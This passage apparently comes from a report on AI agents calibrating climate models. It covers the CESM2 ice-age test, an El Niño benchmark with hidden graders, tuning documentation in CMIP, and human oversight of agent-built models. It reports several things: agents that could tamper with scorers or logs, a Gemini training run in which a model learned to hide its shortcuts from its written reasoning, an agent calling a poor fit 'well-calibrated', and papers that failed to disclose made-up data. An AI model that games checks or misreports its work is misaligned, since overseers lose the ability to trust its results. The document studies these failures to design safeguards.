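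Some climate scientists make the deeper objection that a good match with the past may reveal little about a future climate unlike any that people have observed. Steele and Werndl point out that withholding part of the past record doesn't help with this problem. Testing the model against a very different climate might help.

### The ice-age test that CESM2 failed

CESM2 is the second version of the Community Earth System Model, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Its developers adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds to match the record of twentieth-century warming, and the model reproduces the size of that warming well. It also matches many other observations better than the previous version did. But its climate sensitivity was 5.6 kelvin, compared with 2 to 4 kelvin in earlier versions.

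*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021), by Jiang Zhu and colleagues, describes a simulation of the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The model cooled by more than 11 degrees Celsius, while chemical and biological traces of past temperatures suggest about 5.6 degrees (range 4.4 to 6.8). NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation* attributes the excess cooling to an unrealistically strong cloud feedback and concludes that the model's high climate sensitivity is also unrealistic.

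The ice age is a good test because the team used preindustrial aerosol emissions in both the ice-age run and the run it was compared with, so changes in aerosols could not offset excessive sensitivity. The two models in the earlier worked example of past warming both warmed by 0.85 kelvin, but their feedback parameters were −1.3 and −0.8. If ice sheets and low carbon dioxide reduce the forcing by, say, 6 watts per square metre, the first model cools by 4.6 kelvin and the second by 7.5.

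The team then looked for the faulty code by swapping cloud formulas one at a time in 100-year simulations on a coarser grid. It did not retune the parameters in the ice-age runs, so the differences come from the code.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (K) | Climate sensitivity (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All cloud formulas from the previous version | 6.3 | 3.7 |
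| Old formula for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old formula for ice formation | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New formulas, without the cap on ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New formulas, without the cap and with shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Part of the problem was a cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud, left over from an older version. The cap was the sum of the crystals from each known source. When the developers introduced a new formula for ice formation, they did not include its crystals in the sum. New ice could then increase the mass of ice in a cloud but not the number of crystals, so the crystals became too large and fell out too fast. As in the Max Planck model, clouds with less ice have less to turn into liquid as the climate warms, which makes the model more sensitive.

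Removing only the cap caused a new error, giving clouds in the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere roughly ten times as many ice crystals as observations suggest. Shortening the model's time step for cloud processes from 10 minutes to 75 seconds largely corrected the number.

The repaired version has a sensitivity of 3.9 kelvin, and its aerosols cool the planet about 20 per cent less through their effect on clouds. It still simulates twentieth-century warming well, so simulating the ice age could distinguish a model with a sensitivity of about 6 kelvin from one with a sensitivity of about 4 when comparison with the temperature record could not.

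The test is itself uncertain, because the simulations left out the extra dust of the ice age and the size of the ice sheets' effect is not known precisely. Letting the vegetation respond would have cooled the repaired model by more than one additional degree. Even without the vegetation response, the team expected the cooling to reach about 7.3 degrees if the simulation continued, slightly more than the evidence allows.

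The ice age is also no longer an independent test of the repaired model, because the team used it to choose the repairs. However, a separate study of Arctic clouds supports the repairs, as it had already found the fault in the cap. Warm periods could provide a new test, since the standard CESM2 also overestimated the temperature changes of the Pliocene and of the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago.

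### What an agent has already read

An agent knows far more of the published record than any one modeller. An agent asked today to repair CESM2 without seeing the ice-age data might still have learned in training that the ice age was roughly 6 degrees colder and that scientists consider the model too sensitive. This is leakage, in which information about a test reaches the tuner by another route. Blocking the agent's internet access doesn't remove what it learned in training.

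Steele and Werndl's remedy for old evidence is hard to apply to an agent. A modeller can often name the papers behind a plausible range for a parameter, and a colleague can check whether those papers used the temperature record. But the range a language model proposes comes from a huge number of texts, and nobody can reliably work out what it would have proposed if it hadn't been trained on some of them.

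An agent's memory of withheld data weakens the test less when the data are detailed observations than when they are well-known averages. Past warming is a single number, whereas ten years of monthly rainfall on a grid of 10,000 cells is 1.2 million numbers. An agent is unlikely to remember all of those, and even if it did, it couldn't encode them in a climate model's few dozen adjustable parameters. But the agent could also remember parameter values that someone else had fitted to the withheld years, which would defeat the test without the agent remembering any of the observations.

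### An exam with hidden graders

*SciExam for ENSO*, published in October 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to test climate models that agents built. ENSO is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. Each agent had to model five monthly quantities: the surface temperatures of the central and eastern Pacific, the depth of the warm layer in the west, an ocean current and a wind. The model had to take the form

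dX = f(X, t) dt + Σ(X, t) dW

where X is the state of the five quantities, f describes how they influence one another, and Σ sets the strength of the random disturbances dW. The agents chose f and Σ.

They worked through three stages within a shared limit of six hours:

1. The agent turned raw observations from 1980 to 2014 into the five monthly series. It could not continue until they matched a correctly processed version.
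2. It wrote its own diagnostics, the checks it would later use to judge its model. The instructions described what the exam would test, but not the formulas or the weights. The harness then made the diagnostics read-only.
3. It built and revised the model, with only those diagnostics as feedback. The hidden graders, the published model used for comparison and the observations after 2014 were all outside the agent's container.

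The data check in the first stage prevents the agent from altering the data to fit its model, a problem that rarely arises when people tune models to existing data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that tuning has one advantage over prediction, because nobody can have doctored the data to fit a model that did not yet exist. That advantage is lost when the same agent prepares the data and builds the model, because it could go back and change the data.

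An agent can't change frozen diagnostics to suit its results, but it can still fit its model too closely to them, so the benchmark also needs the hidden graders.

| Part of the score | Weight | What the hidden graders test | Observations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.3 | Whether 2,100 simulated years have realistic swings, seasons and types of event | 1950–2019 |
| Consistency | 0.3 | Whether the model can reconstruct some of the five quantities from the others | 1980–2014 |
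| Prediction | 0.4 | Whether forecasts up to a year ahead beat the assumption that nothing will change | 2015–2024 |

The statistics score combines five groups of checks. To guard against cancelling errors, it gives half the weight to their average and half to the worst group. A model that scores 0.9 in four groups and 0.1 in the fifth has an average of 0.74 but a final score of 0.42.

The six agent systems that beat the published model scored as follows.

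| Model | Statistics | Consistency | Prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.715 | 0.639 | 0.274 | 0.515 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.620 | 0.570 | 0.305 | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.443 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.548 | 0.589 | 0.247 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.412 | 0.595 | 0.252 | 0.403 |
| Published model | 0.727 | 0.323 | 0.157 | 0.378 |

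The other six scored between 0.054 and 0.369. The published model still has the best statistics. Its developers had mainly checked those statistics and the model's ability to reconstruct unobserved quantities, and had not tuned it to this combined score. However, they had used observations from all three test periods, while the agents had files for only 35 years. The result doesn't depend much on the weights. The same six systems win with equal weights, and five do with a weight of 0.4 on statistics.

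The hidden graders also exposed problems that the agents' own checks missed or that the agents didn't correct in time. Claude Opus 5 had a version that scored 0.508 but finished with one at 0.440. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 0.452 to 0.351. Both agents were still experimenting near the end, and their frozen diagnostics did not prompt them to return to the better version.

### What happened when the agent knew less or more

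The language models' training data may have included the withheld years, even though the agents' files did not. Observations of El Niño are widely published, and so is the model used for comparison. The instructions barred agents from using publications that already contain a complete calibrated model, but they could not remove what a language model had already learned from its training data.

The benchmark's developers looked for this kind of leakage by rerunning Claude Fable 5.1 with every calendar year replaced by a relative label. In two further runs, they gave it web access.

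| Information available | Final score | Best score | Prediction part of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task materials only | 0.515 | 0.531 | 0.297 |
| Task materials with the years hidden | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Literature and outside data | 0.386 | 0.475 | 0.280 |
| Literature only | 0.406 | 0.528 | 0.306 |

With the calendar years hidden, the agent still easily beat the published model. Its prediction score, the only part that relies entirely on the withheld years, fell by about 5 per cent, while its statistics score fell by 11 per cent. If the agent had mainly been recalling what happened after 2014, the prediction score should have fallen most. This is encouraging, but an agent that can still see the record might recognise the very strong El Niños of 1982 and 1997 from the shape of the curve alone.

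In the run with outside data, the agent chose the wrong target, the forecasters' index mentioned earlier, and its final model scored barely higher than the published one. In the run with only the literature, the agent's best version was about as good as the one it built offline. It also had a simpler structure, in which every link between two quantities had a physical explanation. But the agent went on to try other versions and finished with a much lower score.

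The developers did only one run for each of these conditions and for each of the twelve systems. Repeating a run under the same conditions might change its result by as much as these runs differ from one another. The comparison shows that a good model is possible without the calendar years, but not how much the agent's knowledge usually helps or harms.

A good score on the hidden tests also did not show what causes strong El Niño events. Some of the best agent-built models produced these events through nonlinear interactions and others through random disturbances. The developers could simplify GPT-5.5's model to fit either explanation, and the two versions scored 0.398 and 0.395. Two models can therefore pass the same withheld test through different mechanisms, and they might give different results in a warmer climate.

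### How repeated testing uses up withheld data

Each time a tuner learns a test result and changes the model in response, the withheld data become a little more like tuning data. Suppose each version of a model with a serious fault has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one faulty version passes is then 40 per cent for 10 versions and 92 per cent for 50. An agent that can submit a new version every few minutes would submit 50 within a day, without seeing any of the withheld observations.

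A harness can slow this down by limiting the number of tests, recording every one and returning only a pass or a fail. It can also hold back a second set of data for one final test, after which nobody may change the model. If the model fails and the team repairs it, the next final test needs new data.

People can make a withheld test less independent of the models it tests. *SciExam for ENSO* used the hidden graders to decide which simplifications of the agents' models to keep, so it warns that the resulting improvements should be treated with caution. It also released the graders and data, and future language models may train on them. New observations of the Pacific can replace the old test years, but each new year of data takes a year to collect.

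### Which tests keep their force

Future observations are the safest test, because no agent can have read them. A year or two of observations provides useful evidence about El Niño forecasts, but testing climate sensitivity takes much longer. If forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre each decade, a model that warms by 0.5 kelvin for each watt per square metre will warm by 0.20 kelvin per decade, and one that warms by 0.67 kelvin will warm by 0.27. The difference takes about 15 years to reach 0.1 kelvin, the typical effect of natural variability on a century's warming.

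Data on past climates are available now and can expose compensating errors that do not show up in simulations of recent warming. An agent may know how cold the ice age was, but the model has to produce that cooling with the same equations and parameters it uses for the present. The test is therefore still useful, provided that the agent cannot add a correction that applies only to the ice age. A centre should also keep some past climates out of development, so that it can still test the model after using the others to repair it.

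Hiding some quantities tests whether a model relates them correctly to the others. The consistency test in the El Niño benchmark used years that the agents had already seen, but the winds and currents had to be inferred from temperature alone. An agent that had matched each quantity separately but got the links between them wrong would do badly. For a global model, a centre could tune the energy balance and then check cloud brightness and cloud cover against each other. The agent should not know in advance which relationships the centre will check, because it could tune the model to match those too.

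Synthetic cases, such as Tirapongprasert and Ho's cosmological tests, are the only tests with known correct parameters, and the agent cannot have read the answer anywhere. Their weakness is that the model's equations are exactly right, as they are when tuning methods are tested on Lorenz-96.

A modeller could make the test harder by creating the artificial observations with one version of a model and giving the agent another version with a deliberate fault, such as sea ice that reflects too little sunlight. The modeller would know the correct cloud parameters and could see whether the agent changed them to hide the fault, or left them alone and reported that the model could not match the observations.

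## Can an agent's written record make tuning transparent?

An agent's written record can list every setting the agent tried, which human tuners have seldom done, but it is much less reliable about why the agent chose a particular setting. Readers need both kinds of information, because they can only judge how meaningful a match with observations is if they know what the tuner could have changed and which observations the tuner had already used. Climate modellers have been asking one another for such records for about ten years, with limited success.

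### Why modellers left tuning out

Hourdin and colleagues suggest two reasons why climate centres wrote so little about tuning. Many modellers saw it as an unavoidable but dirty part of the job, more tinkering than science, and not worth describing in a journal. Some may also have feared that writing about it openly would give arguments to people who wanted to discredit climate projections. CMIP5 did not require centres to describe their tuning, and at best they did so in the papers that introduced their models.

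Modellers disagree about how much that fear mattered. Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute told the journal *Science* in 2016 that the community had become defensive. A post on the blog RealClimate calls the idea of a taboo demonstrably untrue, since papers and the blog itself had discussed tuning, but says most descriptions were brief and hard to compare. Its writer was then working on a paper about tuning at the US centres. In the comments, a reader counted 22 papers in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* that mentioned tuning in the abstract, only 6 from before 2015. The count doesn't allow for the journal's growth, but it suggests that modellers had begun to write about tuning more often.

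Schmidt and colleagues add that model development has become harder to follow as models have gained components. They explain that this also matters to people who never tune a model, because researchers increasingly give more weight to models that match observations well, which favours models tuned to those observations. Suppose each model's weight is one divided by the square of its error. A model that was tuned to match a quantity and has an error of 0.1 kelvin then gets nine times the weight of a model that wasn't and has an error of 0.3 kelvin, even if its physics is no better.

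### What modellers asked one another to disclose

Hourdin and colleagues asked every centre to publish a document on its tuning alongside its CMIP6 data. It would cover single parameterizations, whole components and the coupled model separately, and would state:

- which targets the team used, and how much weight it gave to the overall climate compared with process-oriented metrics
- whether the energy budget balanced once the team had tuned the components, or needed a final adjustment in the coupled model
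- how far the team used the record of twentieth-century warming, and whether it adjusted the forcing or the feedbacks
- which parameters the team struggled with, or pushed to their limits to correct a particular fault.

The last item is probably the most useful for finding compensating errors, because a parameter at the edge of its range may be making up for a fault elsewhere in the model. Hourdin and colleagues also wanted centres to publish versions of a model that differ only in their tuning, which the RealClimate post supports.

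Schmidt and colleagues then described how six US centres, three of which had not taken part in the earlier survey, tune their models. Their methods are broadly similar but differ in ways that affect how a reader should interpret the models. Some centres aim for today's energy surplus, and others for the near-perfect balance that presumably held around 1850. Some test their parameters in weather forecasts, and some explicitly use the record of past warming.

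The entry for ACME, the US Department of Energy's model, shows what such a disclosure can contain. The team tunes the atmosphere in runs of 2 to 10 years, adjusting cloud parameters until the energy balance for 1850 is close to zero. It also tries to reduce errors in rainfall, sea-level pressure, winds and several other fields. It checks how strongly aerosols cool the planet through their effect on clouds, and adjusts this cooling if it exceeds 1.5 watts per square metre, which would seem inconsistent with the observed warming. The team also monitors climate sensitivity, but had not yet seen a value it considered unacceptable.

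A reader who knows this should give ACME somewhat less credit for matching past warming, because the team would have corrected one likely cause of a mismatch.

Even a frank description leaves some doubt about what a team tuned to. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish tuning targets from results that modellers monitor and investigate only if they look wrong. One such result is the preindustrial global temperature, which ranged from 12.0 to 14.8 degrees Celsius in the CMIP5 models, although scientists know the real value to within about half a degree. But a team that investigates a result often enough will end up tuning to it, and its members may not remember how often they investigated.

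### CMIP6 asked about tuning, and CMIP7 does not

CMIP6 did try to collect this information. *Formal documentation for CMIP6* (2017), a plan by ES-DOC, the project that gathers model descriptions for CMIP, lists tuning among the properties that centres should describe. The questionnaire for centres had a tuning section, which covered the measures a centre had used and how it had balanced its model's energy and fresh water budgets. In *Tuning CMIP6 extension*, sea-ice modellers asked for more detail, such as which "knobs" a team had turned and what sea-ice state it was aiming for.

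The questionnaire's tuning section did not ask which parameters a centre had tuned. According to ES-DOC's *"Top Level" Information*, a list of reviewers' comments on the questionnaire, a modeller at the UK Met Office was glad of this, because the Met Office could not have answered. The Met Office doesn't always tune by choosing a set of parameters, and much of its tuning involves comparing patterns rather than single scores. Modellers who work this way would have to take notes as they go, because they can't reconstruct the details afterwards.

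Few centres completed the questionnaire. *Advances in Collaborative Documentation Support for CMIP6* (Pascoe, Hassell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 10 of 49 modelling groups had published descriptions of 22 of the 130 models, some of them only partial. By December 2021, coverage had reached 26 per cent, which *CMIP Documentation* (Hassell, Guilyardi and colleagues, 2021) calls lower than hoped. The ES-DOC team wrote the descriptions of the experiments itself, and these were 100 per cent complete by then.

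These figures count model descriptions. Nobody seems to have published a count of the answers about tuning, but at the end of 2021 no more than about a quarter of CMIP6 models can have had such an answer in the official record. Some centres, including IPSL and the Max Planck Institute, described their tuning in papers instead, and the Max Planck Institute also published its experiment notes. The official record has since become harder to use. CMIP warns on its website that some descriptions are incomplete and that ES-DOC is unavailable online for technical reasons.

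For CMIP7, the organisers replaced the questionnaire with a much shorter form, the Essential Model Documentation. CMIP's *Essential Model Documentation* (2024) explains that centres had found the CMIP6 requirements too time-consuming, and that people who needed the information had to contact the centres directly. A centre must complete the new form before it can publish any CMIP7 data, according to CMIP's updates for modelling groups (2026).

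The new form has no field for tuning. The published schema for version 1.0 (CMIP, 2026) lists ten fields for the model as a whole: its name, family, release year, calendar, description and references, and four fields about its components. According to CMIP's guidance for modellers, the remaining sections cover each component and its grid. *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7*, an early draft by Hassell and Levavasseur (2024), shows how detailed these sections can be. It has fields for the average grid spacing to three significant figures and the thickness of the model's top layer, but not for the observations that the centre tuned to. A centre may mention its tuning in the free-text description or cite a paper about it, but it doesn't have to.

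CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* describes a completed record as enough to reconstruct what a centre ran. That may be true of the components and grids, but the record doesn't have to include the cloud parameters, so two versions of a model that differ only in tuning could have almost identical entries under different names.

Keeping the form short makes sense because a few facts about every model may be more useful than a full account of a quarter of them. The CMIP6 figures also suggest that labour was a large part of the problem, because coverage was complete where the modelling centres did not have to do the writing. When an agent does the tuning, software can do much of this work.

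### What the harness can record by itself

Every proposal and result passes through the harness, so it can save them all with almost no extra effort, including the failed attempts that papers usually leave out. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues say that such a record lets people audit their agent's search for cancer parameters. A log like this could supply much of what Hourdin and colleagues requested.

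| Information requested | What the harness can record | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and weights | The formula for the score, and every change to it | Why they chose these targets |
| How the energy budget was balanced | Every parameter change and the balance after each run | Whether the resulting clouds are believable |
| Use of past warming | Whether the agent received historical runs or temperature records | Whether they had past warming in mind when they chose a version |
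| Parameters pushed to their limits | Final values compared with the permitted ranges, and proposals outside them | Where the ranges came from |
| Versions that differ only in tuning | Every setting that passed the tests | Which settings differ in substance |

The log is especially useful for checking whether past warming influenced the tuning. A modeller who has seen the temperature record can't be sure whether it influenced a decision. An agent's harness can record exactly which results the agent had received before each proposal. If these never included past warming, the temperature record can only have influenced the agent through its instructions or training. The log can also show how often the agent changed a parameter just after a monitored result left its range, and so whether monitoring had turned into tuning.

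The harness can use simple arithmetic to find parameters near the limits of their allowed ranges. The IPSL team allowed its scaling factor for the fall speed of ice to vary from 0.3 to 2 and chose 0.8, which is 29 per cent of the way along the range. A value of 1.95 would be 97 per cent of the way along, and the harness could flag it for a modeller to examine.

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. If an agent wrote 100 words to explain each of 2,400 simulations, the number that the IPSL team ran, the explanations alone would come to 240,000 words. The centre needs a summary, and the harness, not the agent, should compile it from the recorded numbers. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes failed to disclose faults such as made-up data, and Luo and colleagues found these faults much easier to detect with the system's logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

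### A confident diagnosis of a bad fit

The reasons in a log can be wrong. The *HydroAgent* paper by Li and colleagues contains a sample diagnosis in which a language model calls a river simulation "well-calibrated" at a score of 0.22. The simulated flood peak was far too low, and its timing was off by 32 hours. A score of 0.22 means the squared errors are 78 per cent as large as if the simulation had predicted the average flow at every hour. A peak that is wrong by more than a day is useless for flash flood warnings.

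This example shows that a fluent explanation is no evidence of a good fit. One example can't show how often agents make this mistake, and newer models may make it less often. The mistake was easy to spot because the score contradicted the agent's explanation. A harness can make such contradictions visible by showing the measured errors next to every diagnosis.

A wrong explanation is harder to notice when the score improves. In this invented log entry, the agent has to predict the result before the harness runs the simulation.

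| Item | Entry for trial 212 |
|---|---|
| Change | Ice fall-speed factor lowered from 0.8 to 0.7 |
| Stated reason | The model has too little high cloud |
| Prediction | High cloud rises by 2 percentage points, and the energy balance hardly changes |
| Result | High cloud rises by 0.2 points, and the energy balance moves 0.6 W/m² closer to its target |
| Outcome | The score improves, and the harness keeps the setting |

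The failed prediction shows that the high clouds hardly changed and that the score improved because of the energy balance. Someone who read only the reason and the outcome would think that the agent had repaired the clouds. The agents that edited climate emulators for Pantiukhin and colleagues recorded predictions in a similar way, and their many failed predictions were informative too.

### A reason that leaves out the real one

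An agent can also give a plausible, even correct, reason that had little to do with its choice. Nothing guarantees that a language model's explanation describes how it chose the values.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

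The same could happen to a centre that trains its own tuning agent, as Li and colleagues did for rivers. Suppose the centre penalised the agent whenever it admitted in a rationale that it had brightened the clouds to offset dark sea ice. The agent would probably admit this less often, but it might go on introducing compensating errors as often as before. The centre could instead penalise what the harness measured, such as clouds brighter than satellite data allow. Modellers who kept quiet about tuning for fear of critics had a similar incentive, since disclosure would have drawn the criticism.

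Google's result comes from a single training run and did not involve calibration. It also applies less directly to a centre that uses a finished agent without training it further. Such a centre still depends on the supplier's training, which it usually can't inspect.

### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

A correct prediction shows that the agent's explanation fits the climate model, but not that the explanation led to the choice. To test that, a modeller can take away the stated reason and see whether the agent still makes the same choice. Suppose the agent says that it lowered the ice fall speed because there was too little high cloud. The modeller could proceed as follows:

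1. Restore everything the agent had read just before this proposal.
2. Ask for a new proposal 20 times, because a language model's answers vary.
3. Change the high-cloud result in the history to a satisfactory value, and ask another 20 times.
4. Compare how often the agent lowers the fall speed.

If it does so 18 times with the original history and 17 times with the altered one, the lack of high cloud was probably not the reason, but if it does so only 3 times with the altered history, the lack of high cloud probably was. Luo and colleagues used the same principle. They reversed the test results of finished experiments and found that the two research systems changed their choices.

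This test needs no new climate simulations, so a centre could apply it to the most important decisions in a search. It wouldn't work on a human modeller, who would remember the first answer. The test can mislead if the altered history contradicts itself, for example if high cloud looks normal but the outgoing heat still suggests there is too little, so the modeller running the test would have to alter the related results as well.

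### What a useful record contains

The harness should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it, because an agent that tampers with a scorer could also tamper with a log. The El Niño benchmark kept its hidden graders outside the agent's container, and a centre could store its log there too. Agents may need to read part of the history, but the harness can leave rejected cheats out of the version they see so that other agents don't copy them. People would still see the full version.

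The agent's log should include the discarded runs and every attempt at a withheld test. The more versions the agent tests, the more likely a faulty one is to pass by luck, and a reader who learns only that the final model passed can't tell whether it was the first version tested or the fiftieth.

The log needs a separate entry for each change to the targets, giving the old and new formulas, the person or agent who made the change, and the results they had already seen. If a team drops the polar regions from the score after 300 runs, a reader will want to know whether those runs had shown a problem with sea ice. The harness should therefore save the simulated fields, or at least their monthly averages, as well as the scores. Anyone can then calculate how the earlier runs would have scored under the new formula and how the final model scores under the old one. If the agent can edit code, the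 log also needs every version of the code.

The record should also give the language model's exact version and include its instructions word for word. The language models that Li and colleagues compared got very different results on the same river. Small details of the instructions, such as the order of the tuning targets, could also affect the result, since Agent Laboratory tended to choose whatever came first on a list.

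Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the work. Repeating the simulations requires the climate model's code, parameter values, input data and starting conditions, and details of the computer system. Repeating the search is harder, because an agent may choose differently the second time and the supplier may have withdrawn the version used. A centre that uses an open-weight AI model can keep a copy. It can also run the search several times and publish all the results. Liang and colleagues' repeated searches reached similar scores with very different parameter values. Even a complete log of one search would not have shown this.

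A harness records only what passes through it. If a modeller dislikes the past warming that a finished version of the model simulates, deletes the project and restarts the agent with new instructions, the final log will look as though past warming played no part in the tuning. The modelling centre therefore has to keep the logs of abandoned searches too, with a note on why someone stopped each one.

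CMIP7 already gives centres a way to publish all this. Its form requires references for each model, and the 2024 draft explains how a technical report without a permanent identifier can get one from a public archive. A centre could deposit its tuning log in such an archive and cite it in the form, without waiting for CMIP to add a question about tuning.

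## Which tuning decisions should stay with people?

People should keep five decisions when an agent tunes a climate model: which targets count and by how much, how much structural error to allow, which parameter values are physically acceptable, when to stop tuning and change the model, and whether the finished model is fit for its use. The agent needs targets, tolerances and parameter ranges before it can calculate a score, so people can't tell from the score whether those were chosen well. They also can't tell from it whether the model needs a different equation, or whether a model tuned to today's climate will work in a warmer one.

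Gentine and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a division of labour, for legoESM, the Earth system model written mostly by agents.

### Choices that a score can't make

Tuning targets often conflict. In a test of legoESM's atmosphere before calibration, the simulated Earth had too little cloud and reflected 90.7 watts per square metre of sunlight in December 2001, compared with 108.8 in satellite data. Yet the air near the surface was 2.5 kelvin too cold. An agent could add cloud to correct the reflected sunlight, but that would probably make the land even colder. Thinning the clouds to warm the land would increase the error in reflected sunlight. A weighted score would produce a compromise, but which one would depend on the weights. A person has to decide whether any such compromise is acceptable or whether the conflict is a sign of another fault.

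Someone also has to choose and justify the allowance for structural error. With an allowance of 20 watts per square metre, the 18-watt shortfall in reflected sunlight would count as acceptable. An agent that could change the allowance could succeed by raising it, without improving the model.

The rain schemes that Lamb retuned show why people need to judge which parameter values are acceptable. Three of them calculate the number of new raindrops by dividing the mass of new rain by the mass of one new drop. Lamb fitted all three to the same droplet simulations. The table gives the fitted drop masses as radii.

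| Scheme | Radius of a new raindrop, as published (micrometres) | After retuning (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Khairoutdinov and Kogan | 25 | 39 |
| Seifert and Beheng | 40 | 92 |
| Berry and Reinhardt | 40 | 94 |

The largest of these drops has 14 times the mass of the smallest. The sizes can't all be right, so at least some must be compensating for something else in the formula. Retuning also raised a constant in Seifert and Beheng's scheme from 600 to 25,390, which is less worrying than it looks because the constant has no meaning outside its formula. The error on simulations kept out of the fitting fell by about four fifths, so withheld data alone would have given no reason to doubt the drop sizes. A cloud physicist has to look at the 92-micrometre value to decide whether to accept it as a useful effective value or reject it as unphysical.

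The legoESM project also had to decide when to stop adjusting a formula. The land model met most of its criteria within a few rounds. But it evaporated so much water that the soil dried out, so the project replaced the evaporation formula.

For soil carbon, the agents revised both parameters and structure until the starting amounts looked realistic, which is a riskier point to stop at. In a steady state, the amount of stored carbon equals the yearly input multiplied by the average time carbon stays in the soil. In a separate land simulation, legoESM's plants took up 199 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while estimates based on observations range from 120 to 146. An agent that had to match only the stored amount could offset an input that is 50 per cent too high by keeping carbon in the soil for two thirds of the right time. The stored amount would look right, but the soil could respond wrongly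 to warming.

### A contract, reference codes and a second agent

Besides units and conserved quantities, the scientists' contract specified the permitted formulas, the literature to follow and the acceptance criteria for each component. Automatic checks enforced much of this whenever the code changed. For example, code could take physical constants only from one central list, and had to stop with an error if someone requested an unknown formula, rather than silently use another. A further test confirmed that each check was capable of failing.

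When a trusted program already existed, the agents had to reproduce its results within a numerical tolerance. In a simplified ocean basin, legoESM's sea surface temperature differed from that of NEMO, an established ocean model, by 0.005 degrees Celsius after 360 days.

The tests became harder in stages:

1. An agent from a different model family reviewed every substantial piece of code. Claude wrote most of the code, and a reviewer based on OpenAI's Codex looked for faults in it.
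2. Small tests checked individual pieces for accuracy and physical realism.
3. Single processes had to reproduce cases with a known theoretical answer.
4. Several processes ran together, in published benchmarks and finally in global simulations of the atmosphere or ocean alone.

The tests came to about 824,000 lines, a third more than the model itself.

The reviewing agent often found subtle errors and challenged the first agent's choices. Such a review helps less if both agents tend to miss the same errors, and Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Suppose that the coding agent makes 100 serious errors and a reviewer finds 80 per cent of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 20 remain after one review and 4 after two. If neither agent can recognise 30 of them, 44 remain after one review and about 33 after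 two. More reviewers of the same kind would find only about 3 more. A conservation check or a reference program could find some of the other 30, because neither depends on a language model's judgement.

Formal checks also have limits, as an accident in Lamb's experiments shows. Ten language models each made ten attempts to turn Berry and Reinhardt's rain scheme into code, but the papers Lamb gave them lacked its rate equations, which appear in a later part of the series. Even so, 74 of the 100 programs passed every structural test: they ran, conserved mass, stayed stable and allowed automatic differentiation. Some models may have remembered the equations from training, but a program can clearly pass these tests without anyone having checked that its physics is right.

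### Ten bad cells in ten thousand

Gentine and colleagues report that the agents wrote good code quickly but also invented things, sometimes in ways that were hard to notice. When the agents lost track of the objective, they added unneeded features or used computing time on irrelevant work. The scientists had to keep making choices about the physics, such as whether to replace a simple formula with a more complex one. They also requested experiments that switched off a single process to see what it contributed. This exchange with the agents slowed the project, but the team thinks it improved the result considerably.

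The most instructive errors were in a few ocean grid cells next to undersea slopes, where the errors in legoESM's calculated rates of change were as large as the rates themselves. At most grid cells, the rates matched the reference model's to three or four digits. The cells near slopes matter because the pressure of water against undersea ridges helps set the strength of the current around Antarctica.

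An invented example shows how an average hides this. Suppose that 9,990 cells have an error of 0.05 per cent and 10 have an error of 100 per cent. The average error is then

(9,990 × 0.05 + 10 × 100) / 10,000 ≈ 0.15 per cent

which looks excellent, although the current may depend on the 10 bad cells.

The team found these errors by starting both models from an identical ocean state and comparing the contribution of each process separately, summed over regions that matter for the circulation. The errors were a missing supply of fresh water from rivers, coefficients that a person or an agent had changed to keep the model stable, and differences between the two models' calculations near boundaries. Tuning could have hidden any of them. For example, a modeller who saw only that the Antarctic current was too weak might have adjusted friction until the current's strength was right.

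One error in the atmosphere, faint traces of the grid, showed up in maps of the north–south wind but not in the usual error measures. The team therefore made comparing the maps a separate requirement.

### Lower errors that still needed a judge

The legoESM calibrations used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. They therefore show what people have to judge after a search, but not how well a language model searches.

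For the land surface, the team tuned soil-water and surface parameters for each type of vegetation to match annual average temperatures in the ERA5 reconstruction. The global error fell from 1.09 to 0.30 kelvin, with the largest improvements in dry regions that had been too warm. The team also checked the land's albedo, because a search can cool the ground by making it reflect more sunlight. The albedo error rose from +0.002 to +0.004, far too small a change to suggest that the search had done this. But land also cools when more water evaporates from it, and the search could adjust soil-water parameters, so a reviewer should check evaporation as well. The published comparison also uses the same annual averages that guided the search.

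For convection, the team compared ten schemes with detailed simulations over sea surfaces at 295, 300 and 305 kelvin (about 22, 27 and 32 degrees Celsius). It looked for one set of parameter values per scheme that worked at all three temperatures. The Tiedtke scheme's score fell from 8.2 to 2.8, where lower is better, but most schemes hardly changed. For two schemes, the tuned parameters depended on the random start of the search and scored slightly worse than the defaults, so a harness should always include the default among the candidates.

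Even after tuning that included the warm case as a target, three schemes became much less accurate as the surface warmed from 295 to 305 kelvin, while another, EDMF, became more accurate. When no single set of parameter values works across the range, the problem is probably in the equations. A scheme that fails at 305 kelvin might be adequate for studying today's cooler oceans, but it is a poor choice for projecting a hotter climate. The combined score doesn't account for the intended use, so someone has to look at the results for the three temperatures separately.

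### One calibration from start to finish

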